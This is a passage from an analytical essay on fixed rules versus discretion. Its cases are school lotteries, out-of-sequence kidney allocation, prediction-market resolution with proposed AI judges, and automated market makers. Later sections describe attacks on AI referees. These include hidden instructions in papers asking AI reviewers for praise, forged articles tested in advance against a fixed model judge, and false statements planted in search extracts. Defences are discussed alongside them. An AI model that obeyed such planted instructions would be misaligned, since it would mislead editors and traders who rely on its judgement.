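Later families would have had a reason to lie. Suppose the music school is worth 10 to Dan, his local school 6 and the science school 2, and the local school always has room. Without swaps, he should list them in that order, and he gets the local school if he loses the music lottery. But if a child with a science place has a 60% chance of swapping it for a music place, Dan should list the science school second. If he then loses the music lottery but wins the science one, he can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 instead of 6, and if he loses both he still gets his local school. He would also be taking a science place from a child who wanted to go there.

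For the following year, Amsterdam gave each child a single lottery number for all schools. Where no other priorities apply, this has the same result as letting the children choose in the order of their numbers. Nobody can then find a willing partner for a swap, because whichever of the two chose first could already have taken the other's place. In simulations based on Amsterdam's data, a single lottery placed more children in their first choice but fewer in their top two or three. The schools had kept their word to the families of 2015 and changed the rule only for families who had not yet acted on it. Amsterdam still uses deferred acceptance, according to Oosterbeek, Rozsos and van der Klaauw (2025).

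### The American kidney list

A kidney from a dead donor is a harder case, because following the rule can mean throwing the kidney away. In the United States, a fixed algorithm ranks the compatible patients for each kidney, mainly by how long they have waited. One of 56 regional organ procurement organisations then offers it to them in that order. A patient's transplant centre can decline the offer for the patient, and centres often do. *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System* reports that more than 80% of kidneys go to someone who was not first on the list.

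Those refusals follow the rules, unlike an out-of-sequence allocation, in which the procurement organisation stops working down the list and offers the kidney to a centre it expects to accept. That centre can often give the kidney to any of its patients, and the skipped centres may never learn that it was available.

Allocating organs out of sequence used to be rare. *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter from the chair of the official workgroup on the practice, puts the rate at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,595 kidneys allocated this way in 2024, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from dead donors.

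The two figures probably differ mostly because they cover different organs. Wilkerson's letter doesn't name an organ, but its figure is close to the 19% that Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives for all transplants from dead donors. The counting rules also differ a little. Procurement organisations enter a code when they skip a patient, and the official definition includes any of five codes. Yu and colleagues used four of them, and counted the code for "other" only if the note beside it contained a term such as "expedited" or "aggressive". *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) used the official codes and found 20.2% for kidneys in the year to October 2024.

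All these counts may be too low. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees transplants, described cases in which a centre accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to another. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the record shows an ordinary refusal.

### Were the exceptions worth making?

A kidney deteriorates on ice, and every refusal takes time. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) reports that about 28% of the kidneys in its data went unused. The share rose to 35% if one centre refused a kidney for several of its patients at once before surgeons had even removed it, and to 88% after five such refusals. Continuing down the list one patient at a time could easily waste a kidney like that. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon and one of Yu's co-authors, says in the interview *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective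 Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) that there is "very little debate" that some rescue route is needed. AOPO, the procurement organisations' association, blames policies that make it hard for centres to accept organs.

If procurement organisations were only rescuing kidneys, however, they would leave the list after many refusals. Yu and colleagues found that the median position at which organisations first left the list fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. They also studied 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated by the list and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same person are usually of similar quality, and the one allocated by the list was accepted at a median position of 9. Yet for the other kidney, the median position at which the organisation left the list fell from 393 to 28.

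The second kidneys also travelled farther and spent a median of 24.1 hours on ice, compared with 19.4 for the first. In 2024 only 14.8% of them went to the centre that had accepted the first, although that centre had just shown it would take a kidney from the same donor. Some of this has innocent explanations. One kidney may have been damaged, which the data don't record, and a centre that has accepted one risky kidney may not want two.

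The people who received the second kidneys were better off on average. About 29% had private insurance, compared with 23% of those who got the first. Those who had been on dialysis had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for those who got the first. Black patients received 32% of the second kidneys and 40% of the first. Survival was similar in both groups. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) also found similar four-year survival at one Wisconsin hospital, and no difference by race or sex. But the 89 patients there who received kidneys out of sequence had waited 996 days on average, compared with 1,399 for the other 409.

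It is less clear whether the exceptions saved kidneys. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys that surgeons used between 2020 and 2023, and 41% of the kidneys placed out of sequence were in the better half by the standard risk score. Defenders reply that even more kidneys would have gone to waste without the exceptions. This is possible, since surgeons were also recovering more marginal kidneys, but it is a weak reason to pass over patients when placing one kidney in five.

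Selfish motives probably played a part, so the kidney list isn't a pure case of time inconsistency. In 2020, federal regulators adopted performance measures under which a procurement organisation can lose its certification if too few of its organs reach patients. DocWire News' *Frequency of Kidneys Allocated Out of Sequence* quotes researchers who warned in 2021 that this pressure would make out-of-sequence allocation more common. But people also adapted to the exceptions, as Kydland and Prescott would expect. According to Ladin and Kulkarni, in *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making*, some centres now screen their patients for these kidneys using criteria such as how far they live from the hospital, which patients can't try to meet if they don't know about them.

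### The government's response

In February 2025 the US health secretary issued a directive on allocating organs out of sequence to OPTN, the national transplant network. In May the government demanded a definition precise enough to count cases (OPTN, 2025). The practice had been growing for five years by then. The rules already contained a narrow exception for organs that would otherwise go to waste, but OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes government advice that only transplant centres, not procurement organisations, may use it.

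In August the government launched a public dashboard that shows how often each organisation departs from the list (HRSA, *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*). Becker's Hospital Review reported that the rate across all organs had already fallen to 15.2% in June. For kidneys, He and colleagues found a rate of 16.8% in the year to October 2025, with a turning point after the August action. More recently, *Organ transplant system sees reforms and new safeguards* reported a further drop of more than half within months, based on federal data.

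The share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0% between the two years He and colleagues studied, so fewer exceptions did not lead to more waste overall. Exceptions became less common only among the better kidneys. The rate stayed at about 30% among the riskiest kidneys, which are the most likely to be wasted without an exception. This is encouraging, but the network changed its risk score at the start of the second year, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two changes.

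### An AI that refuses every exception

Suppose an AI runs the kidney transplant list, and procurement staff can ask it to skip patients when a kidney is about to go to waste. Of every 100 kidneys, 10 would be wasted without an exception, and at first the staff ask only for those. If the AI grants any request that sounds convincing, they will learn what convinces it. Because one model handles every kidney in the country, wording that works once will work everywhere. A year later the staff ask for 40 exceptions, and the AI can't tell the 10 from the other 30. Each decision still looks humane, but three quarters of the exceptions take a kidney from a patient whose turn it was. If the AI always refused, nobody would have a reason to invent emergencies.

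But it would also waste 10 kidneys. The 30 kidneys that skipped the list still went to people who needed them, so the lenient AI achieves 100 transplants and the strict one 90. To justify strictness, one therefore has to place a high value on people's places in line or show that skipping them drives donors away. Ladin and Kulkarni think it may reduce donation, but they describe this harm as unexplored.

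The strongest counterexample to strictness is a kidney that has been on ice for 20 hours, that dozens of centres have refused, and that one nearby centre would accept now. Strictness is much easier to defend when it prevents emergencies than when they happen anyway. If a government never builds levees, houses seldom flood, because families don't settle on the flood plain. An AI's strictness can't stop donors from dying with damaged kidneys, so it would have to pass up a willing centre like this one every week.

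### Exceptions written into the rule

A rule can specify how the AI should handle the emergency, so the AI doesn't have to either ignore it or judge it on the spot. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances and still bind whoever applies it, as long as the responses are fixed in advance. Kydland and Prescott's model also allows this, since its policies can depend on anything people can observe.

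Ashlagi and Roth propose such a rule for organs. After each refusal, a published formula would reorder the list using information from the refusals and any biopsy. If a young donor's kidney had a poor biopsy, it would then stop going to young patients who are waiting for something better. Nobody would be jumping the queue, because the rule would have set the new order. *Fixing a Mismatch* makes a similar case for giving older kidneys to older patients nearby, which many surgeons already want to do.

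Britain already has a fast track, in which a few refusals because of the organ's condition trigger an offer to all centres at once. The United States has more than 200 centres, so it would need to make offers to fewer at a time. For example, once a kidney has been on ice for eight hours and five centres have refused it because of its condition, every centre within 250 miles might get an offer, with the kidney going to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts within half an hour. If Ana is 40th and Ben is 300th, and both their centres accept, Ana gets it. If the procurement organisation had called only Ben's centre, Ana's would never have heard about the kidney.

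Writing the exception down is not enough if people can easily trigger it. In 2025, OPTN drafted an expedited route that would have classed any kidney as "hard to place" after more than six hours on ice. In a July letter, HRSA (2025) objected that nobody could check the six hours because the computer system kept overwriting the times. Other criteria were broad enough to cover kidneys that didn't need the route, and nothing would have stopped centres from listing every patient as eligible for it. The agency demanded answers by the end of September and warned that the draft could become "a non-auditable pathway" around the list. A procurement organisation can also let six hours pass by working slowly. Refusals from five centres would be harder for it to arrange, because those centres want good kidneys for their own patients.

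Some emergencies will fit none of the written exceptions. When only a school place is at stake, the AI can follow the rule, record the harm and leave the operator to change the rule for next year, as Amsterdam did with its lottery. When a kidney is at stake, the rule should name a person who may override the AI, and require that person to give reasons and tell the patients who were skipped. The rule should also limit overrides, for example to 1% of kidneys, so that the rate can't rise to 18% unless somebody openly changes the rule.

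## Resistance to tampered evidence: prediction markets and peer review

A rule that offers a kidney to nearby centres after eight hours on ice works only if the recorded time is accurate. Any referee that must find out what happened before applying its rule has the same weakness, because a party who can't change the rule may still be able to change the evidence the referee relies on.

Strategy-proof rules don't prevent this kind of cheating. They can make it best for Ana to report her own preferences honestly, because her true preferences determine which results she likes. But suppose Ben holds 10,000 shares that each pay $1 if a town falls to an army by midnight. He gets $10,000 if the referee decides that the town fell, whether or not it did, so he has no reason to want the right answer. If he can alter a source for $1,000 and this works half the time, he gains $4,000 on average by trying.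 The operator has to make tampering harder, more expensive or easier to detect.

Ben's shares are a typical prediction-market contract. People often read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Traders buy and sell the shares until the event is over, and then someone has to decide which way the contract pays out. This decision is called the resolution.

### How Polymarket settles a bet

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, writes rules for each market that specify the sources, the end date and how to treat unusual cases. It settles bets on short-term cryptocurrency prices using an automatic price feed. For most other questions it uses UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders vote on disputed facts.

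Under Polymarket's rules, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, it becomes final. A dispute leads to a second proposal, and if someone disputes that too, the two sides argue for a day or two before UMA's token holders vote. A proposer who proposes the wrong outcome or proposes too early loses the bond.

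The system is cheap to run because people dispute so few proposals. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes in the blockchain record, a dispute rate of about 1%. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges it studied were to proposals submitted too early.

A trader can buy a share under one wording of a question and have it settled under another, because Polymarket may publish a clarification after trading starts. The clarification must not alter the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications, most of them published after UMA had registered the question but before anyone had proposed an answer.

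A bigger weakness is that the system has no separate way to recognise a wrong outcome because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the winning vote defines the correct one. In March 2025, there was a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "Yes" although the two countries had reached no such agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but the final ruling was still "Yes".

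UMA votes are proportional to tokens held, and a few people hold most of the tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a result. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine holders had half the voting power when a dispute arose over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

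Token holders can also bet on the markets they judge. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the losing side cost almost nothing. Suppose a group that controls the vote buys two million shares at one cent each, for $20,000, and votes for the wrong outcome. The shares pay $2 million. UMA relies partly on token holders' fear that a corrupt ruling would lower the token's price. But if the group's tokens are worth $10 million and lose 10% of their value, the group still makes $980,000. *SoK* adds that a lower token price makes the next attack cheaper.

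UMA also penalises voters who vote incorrectly, but since the majority decides what is correct, an honest voter who expects a dishonest majority has a reason to join it. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond take a suspicious vote to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of those who voted wrongly and compensate the traders. The voters would have to put up tokens worth at least as much as anyone could gain from a false ruling, which is $2 million in this example. The traders would then rely on the reviewer, but only in the few cases that reach one.

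### A map, a suit and an election

In November 2025 Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The market relied on a map of the fighting by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Somebody at the institute edited the map to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The market paid out, and the advance disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some bettors stood to make as much as 33,000%, or about $33,000 on a $100 bet.

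The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) calls the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and doesn't mention betting. The institute removed a researcher's name from its website, but it has not said who made the edit or why. The timing is also unclear, which matters because the edit could have caused the payout only if it came first. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed the capture before 10:48 UTC on November 15, but the institute dates the edit to that night in US Eastern time, roughly half a day later.

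Whatever the motive, the institute had never agreed to settle bets, so it had little reason to guard its maps against gamblers. It told reporters that it strongly objected to this use of them. It now labels the map to show when staff are editing it and when the day's version is final. A market could wait for the final version before paying out, which would at least prevent a payout based on an edit that lasts one night.

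A prediction market's outcome can be disputed even when nobody has tampered with the evidence. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* describes a market on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would be "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between May 22 and June 30, 2025. On June 24 he went to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be of the same cloth but had a less traditional cut, and the BBC called the outfit a black suit. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's token holders voted for "No". The market had drawn more than $200 million in trading. UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

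Both sides were looking at the same photographs, so better protection of the evidence would have made no difference. The rule relied on the ordinary word "suit", which has no precise definition. A token holder who had bet on "No" could vote that way and be indistinguishable from one who sincerely thinks a suit needs a tie.

A third problem is that a market's rule can name two sources that can disagree, as in Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. Rekt's *Hedging Bets* quotes the market's rule, which made "official information from Venezuela" the primary source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. The electoral commission declared that Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2% of the vote, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. UMA's voters resolved the market in favor of the opposition candidate, Edmundo González.

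Maduro's price rose to 95% after the official announcement. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* reports that it fell to 75% by August 2 and 57% by August 5, the day before the ruling. By then traders were largely forecasting how UMA would vote, so the price was no longer much use for learning about the election. Manifold, another prediction site, avoided the ambiguity by stating that its market would pay out on whichever candidate the commission declared the winner. That rule would have paid out on a fraudulent count, but everyone could see this before betting.

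### Hall's fixed AI judge

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (a16z crypto, 2026), the political economist Andrew Hall proposes replacing the voters with a language model that nobody can change once betting starts. The contract's creator would choose a model version, the exact prompt, and the sources the model may consult. A cryptographic commitment on the blockchain would fix these choices, and traders could inspect them before betting. After the event, the model would read the sources, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

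The publisher, the blockchain arm of Andreessen Horowitz, has an interest in the subject. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, one of Polymarket's main competitors. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain projects. These ties are a reason to look for independent tests of his claims, though his arguments can be judged on their merits.

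Hall argues that a good resolution system should resist manipulation, get most resolutions right, let traders see beforehand exactly how it will decide, and be credibly neutral. He thinks a fixed model does well on all four criteria. It owns no tokens and has placed no bets, and no one can bribe it. An attacker would have to corrupt its sources or plant material in its training data long before the contract existed.

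Hall's proposal would have helped most with the suit. Traders could have shown the model photographs of earlier outfits and learned roughly which ones it would count as a suit. The proposal would have done little about the map if the prompt had named that map as the only source, because the model would have read the false advance just as a person would. Hall recommends several independent sources for this reason. In the Venezuela market, the creator would still have had to say which source prevailed, and Manifold did that in one sentence without AI.

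A fixed source can also give an odd result when nobody has tampered with it. Hall describes a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, to be settled by the federal personnel office's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office didn't update its site until November 13, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. An AI judge required to follow that website would have ruled the same way.

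### Can traders price in the errors?

Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that a judge needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can adjust prices for known faults. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model is known to miss one in ten events that happen but never to report one that didn't. A share that pays $1 if the model reports the event then has a 63% chance of paying out, so a trader who buys it for 63 cents breaks even on average despite the model's errors.

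But other people use the price too. A newspaper that doesn't correct for the fault will report a 63% chance of drought, which is seven points too low. A farmer who buys shares as insurance against drought pays a fair price but gets nothing in one drought out of ten.

Pricing also works only if traders can't cause the errors. If Ben discovers that the model believes any article in a certain format, he can buy shares cheaply and then publish such an article. Using a fixed model makes this easier, because he can test hundreds of invented articles on an exact copy before he risks any money. A human committee is less predictable, but Ben can't practise on it. The operator could reduce the danger by keeping the list of sources short and hard to alter, and by giving traders time to challenge a suspicious document before the model reads it.

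Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects instead that language models don't always repeat their answers, so a loser might rerun the judge and win, and there would be no way to say which run should count. If traders knew that a model finds for "Yes" 60% of the time, they could set a fair price, but they would be betting partly on chance and couldn't check whether the operator had run the model more than once.

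Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, presents a product called EigenAI as the answer. Its makers report identical outputs in all 10,000 test runs, which they achieved by requiring the same type of chip and running calculations in a fixed order. The approach is plausible, but the figure comes from the company selling the product, and Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in that company.

Identical outputs also require identical inputs. If the judge searches the web, a rerun a week later may find different pages, so the operator has to save every document the model read. The model also has to remain available, so a contract that runs for a long time needs a downloadable model, which may be weaker than the best model on sale.

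### Agreement with UMA

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models would settle disputed Polymarket questions as UMA had. Five models with web search answered each of 259 disputed questions three times, and each model's majority answer was compared with UMA's final result. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 markets, or 89.58%. Qwen Max agreed in 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228, while the two versions of GPT-4o agreed in 203 and 185.

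This measures agreement with UMA's rulings, some of which may have been wrong. If UMA was wrong in 26 of the 259 markets, about 10%, DeepSeek's accuracy depends on which markets those were. If all 26 were among the 27 where DeepSeek disagreed with UMA, DeepSeek was right in 258. If all 26 were among the 232 where it agreed, it was right in only 206, or 80%. A model that copied the votes of UMA's largest holders could score 100% without being a good referee, and a better judge might have ruled differently in the suit and mineral-deal markets.

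Many of the cases may also have been easy. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's current rules, a market with that history ends without a vote because nobody challenged the second proposal. If the first proposal's only fault was that it came too early, the right answer was probably obvious by the time of the second.

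The models may also have seen the answers. The researchers told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but did not block later pages. A news story about the final ruling would have revealed the answer.

The study also tested how well models could predict from a market's wording whether someone would later dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing would give 50%, perhaps because many disputes depend on later events. So an operator can't expect a model to screen out most troublesome contracts before trading begins.

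### Three models instead of one

Another way to improve AI judging is to have several models vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, whose own staff decide its markets. The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model listed as GPT-5 nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables. All are small or old by current standards. They all read the same search results for each question.

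Individually, the three models matched Kalshi's rulings 81% to 82% of the time. Always answering "No" would have scored 59%. Combining the models' separate votes, with more weight for confident answers, raised agreement to 83.43%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

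One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The search results pointed to cuts of about $825 billion. All three models worked this out but answered "No" because no document in the file confirmed that the bill had become law. The bill had become law, so their unanimous vote was wrong.

Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy after this debate was only 76.11%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones. The study's counts don't support that explanation. The models changed just 88 answers during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two, yet the debating group got about 80 more questions wrong than a majority vote of the independent group. When all three models agreed before debating, they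 were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the independent group. Most of the gap must therefore have arisen before the models read each other's arguments, so the result is weak evidence about whether debate helps.

When the three models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.87% of the time, with 12 errors in 563 questions (47% of the total). An operator could settle such questions automatically and send the rest to people. However, Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new ones.

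Newer models do better on clear questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resolved questions using three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions and found four errors. The estimated error rate is about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. But the researchers had discarded any question that looked ambiguous, so the system would never have had to decide about the suit.

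They also noticed that Gemini tended to rely on the short extracts in search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. This does little harm when nobody is trying to deceive the model, but in a market worth millions, an attacker could exploit it by placing a false statement where it would appear in those extracts.

### Shared mistakes in current models

Better models still make many of the same mistakes as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, though three different companies built them.

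The researchers convert the average correlation, ρ, into a number of independent judges with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A majority of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority scored 68% while the individual models averaged 71%.

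Adding more models doesn't reliably fix this. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right less often than that of the three strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

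None of these studies included an opponent trying to fool the models. Kota's models all read the same search results, so one convincing forgery could have led all three to the same confident wrong answer. An operator that automatically settles unanimous cases would then pay out on the forgery without asking a person. Giving each model different sources would probably protect a market better than giving all three the same ones. The operator could also send every market above a certain value to a person, however confident the models are.

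### Hidden instructions in research papers

In peer review, researchers judge whether a colleague's paper deserves publication. Many now use language models to help, sometimes against the rules. Tampering is easier here than in a prediction market, because the author writes the document that the referee reads. Ana only has to add a line to her own paper, while Ben needed access to somebody else's map.

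In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden text that asked AI reviewers for a favourable review in 17 papers posted online, with authors from 14 universities and institutes. The text was white or tiny, so a person would miss it, but a program that extracted the words from the file would pass it to the model. One author admitted that adding the text was wrong and planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended it as a way to catch lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules.

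That defence fails because the requests were for praise. A trap only needs to make the model leave some harmless mark in the review, whereas a request for praise benefits the author if the reviewer falls for it. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, called such requests misconduct, even though they had banned reviewers from using AI. They compared making such a request to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept.

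ICML itself used the harmless version in 2026. It hid instructions in submitted papers for models to include certain phrases in their reviews, and looked for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. It rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken that agreement. The method worked because the models of early 2026 still often followed hidden instructions, at least innocuous ones.

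A model may be more suspicious of a request for a high score. Developers now train models not to obey instructions inside documents, and models have become better at resisting them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, with its latest safeguards, about 1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 during web browsing succeeded, which it said was still a meaningful risk. This figure is only a rough guide to how a current model would treat a paper, because it comes from browsing rather than reviewing and the model is now a year old.

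Low failure rates are also less reassuring when an author can test instructions before submitting. If a model ignores 99 of every 100 differently worded instructions and the attempts are independent, an author who tries 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and needs to submit only that one. A journal that announces exactly which model it uses makes this testing more effective, just as a fixed judge does in a prediction market.

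Journals can block hidden text more easily than they can make a model immune to it. They can convert each page to an image, have the model read only what a person would see, and compare that with the text in the file. A large difference is a reason for an editor to look. This doesn't stop an author from exaggerating in the visible text, or from filling an appendix with material that the model is known to weigh heavily. A human reviewer who has read the paper can at least notice when the AI's praise doesn't match it.

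## Market makers and the cost of a fixed rule

A referee makes wrong decisions when someone gives it false evidence, but a market maker can lose money even when nobody lies to it, because some traders know something it doesn't.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110, with even odds. One trader in five already knows which, and the others buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker that buys and sells at $100 breaks even on the uninformed traders and loses $10 to each informed one. If it buys at $98 and sells at $102, it loses $8 to each informed trader but gains an average of $2 from each uninformed one. It then breaks even, because there are four uninformed traders for every informed one. The uninformed traders cover its losses to the informed ones through this $4 gap, called the spread. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem, which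 economists call adverse selection, in 1985.

A trading firm can also protect itself by changing its prices when news arrives, but the simplest automated market makers can't, because they set prices with a published formula that responds only to trades.

### Hanson's logarithmic rule

The economist Robin Hanson designed a well-known formula for prediction markets. Let qᵢ be the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, each of which pays $1 if that outcome happens. The market maker keeps track of

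C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)),

where b is a constant that the operator chooses. Each trader pays the amount by which their trade raises C. The price of one more share in outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term for every outcome, so the prices always add up to $1.

For a yes-or-no question with b = 100, C starts at 100 ln 2, or 69.315, and the price of each share starts at $0.50. If Ana buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.408, so she pays about $28.09. The price of "yes" is now about $0.62. She would have paid the same total if she had bought the shares one at a time, and she would get exactly that amount back if she sold them immediately.

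If the answer is "yes", the market maker pays Ana $50 and loses $21.91. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the general formula for this loss as b ln(closing price / opening price), using the prices of the winning outcome. Since no price can exceed $1, the market maker can't lose more than 100 ln(1/0.5), or about $69.31. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that the market maker can't go bankrupt even if the traders are perfectly informed.

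The operator can therefore treat the $69.31 as a budget for buying a forecast. A larger b lets people trade more without moving the price much, but it increases the operator's largest possible loss. With b = 1,000, Ana's purchase would move the price only to about $0.51, and the operator could lose up to $693. The loss is limited because a share never pays more than $1, but this limit does not ensure that the contract will pay out on the right answer.

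### The constant-product rule

Currencies have no such maximum price, so blockchain exchanges use other formulas. The most common one applies to a pool of two currencies that anyone can deposit into. If the pool holds x of one and y of the other, it accepts any trade that keeps x × y the same, apart from a fee that goes to the depositors.

This comes close to Buterin's ideal of credible neutrality, and he was among the first to propose such exchanges. The formula fits on one line and contains no names. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) note in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* that version 2 of Uniswap, the leading exchange of this kind, consists of under a thousand lines of public code that nobody, including its creator, can modify.

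Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $200,000. The product of the two amounts is 20 million, and the price of ether is $2,000. News then pushes the price on other exchanges to $2,420, but the pool's price stays at $2,000 until somebody trades. An arbitrageur, who profits from price gaps between markets, buys ether from the pool until its price there is also $2,420. The pool then holds 90.91 ether and $220,000. Ignoring fees, the arbitrageur has paid $20,000 for 9.09 ether worth $22,000.

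Milionis and colleagues compare the pool with an imaginary trader who buys and sells the same amounts at the outside price. That trader would have received $22,000 for the ether, so the pool's "loss-versus-rebalancing" is $2,000. If ether then falls back to $2,000, an arbitrageur sells the pool 9.09 ether for $20,000 when it is worth $18,182. The pool is back to 100 ether and $200,000, which is why people in the industry call such losses "impermanent". But the imaginary trader would have sold the ether for $22,000 and bought it back for $18,182, a gain of $3,818.

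If prices move continuously and arbitrageurs react instantly, a constant-product pool loses σ²/8 of its value per year, where σ is the annual volatility of the price. This is the even-split case of a formula in *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026). At a volatility of 60%, roughly ether's level over the past year, the loss is 4.5% a year, or $18,000 on a $400,000 pool. A 0.3% fee would recover that amount from $6 million of trading by people with no better information. Fees also reduce the loss, because arbitrageurs have no reason to trade on a price gap smaller than the fee.

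*Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (2023) interprets the loss, among other ways, as the value of the choices a depositor gives up by committing to a price curve in advance. Unlike the government on the flood plain, the pool gains only trust when people foresee that it will follow its rule. Depositors may not notice the loss. In the pool that Milionis and colleagues studied, changes in ether's price accounted for over 99.991% of the variance in returns, leaving almost none for fees and arbitrage.

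### Measured losses

Whether fees cover the losses depends on the pool. Fritsch and Canidio (2024), in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, simulated deposits in Uniswap pools for 2022 and 2023. In one of the busiest version 3 pools, fees were about 80% of arbitrage losses. In the simpler version 2 pools, fees were about three times the losses in 2023.

Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Uniswap Labs, found a similar pattern in trades from February to November 2025. Their paper, *Not All LPs Are Equal*, valued each trade at the outside price 15 seconds later and included fees. In the version 2 pool for ether and USDC (a token worth a dollar) on Ethereum, depositors gained $9.32 per $10,000 traded. In the version 3 pool for the same pair with a 0.05% fee, they lost $1.15 per $10,000, or $5.4 million in total. Depositors in the equivalent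 version 4 pool lost $3.03 per $10,000.

The newer versions let depositors concentrate their money around the current price. Some add money just before a trade and withdraw it seconds later, which earns them fees with little risk. Excluding these short-lived deposits, the loss in the version 3 pool was $1.51 per $10,000, so the people who left their money there did worse than average.

A few firms take most of the arbitrage profit. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 firms extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between Ethereum pools and centralized exchanges, and that the top three took about three quarters of it.

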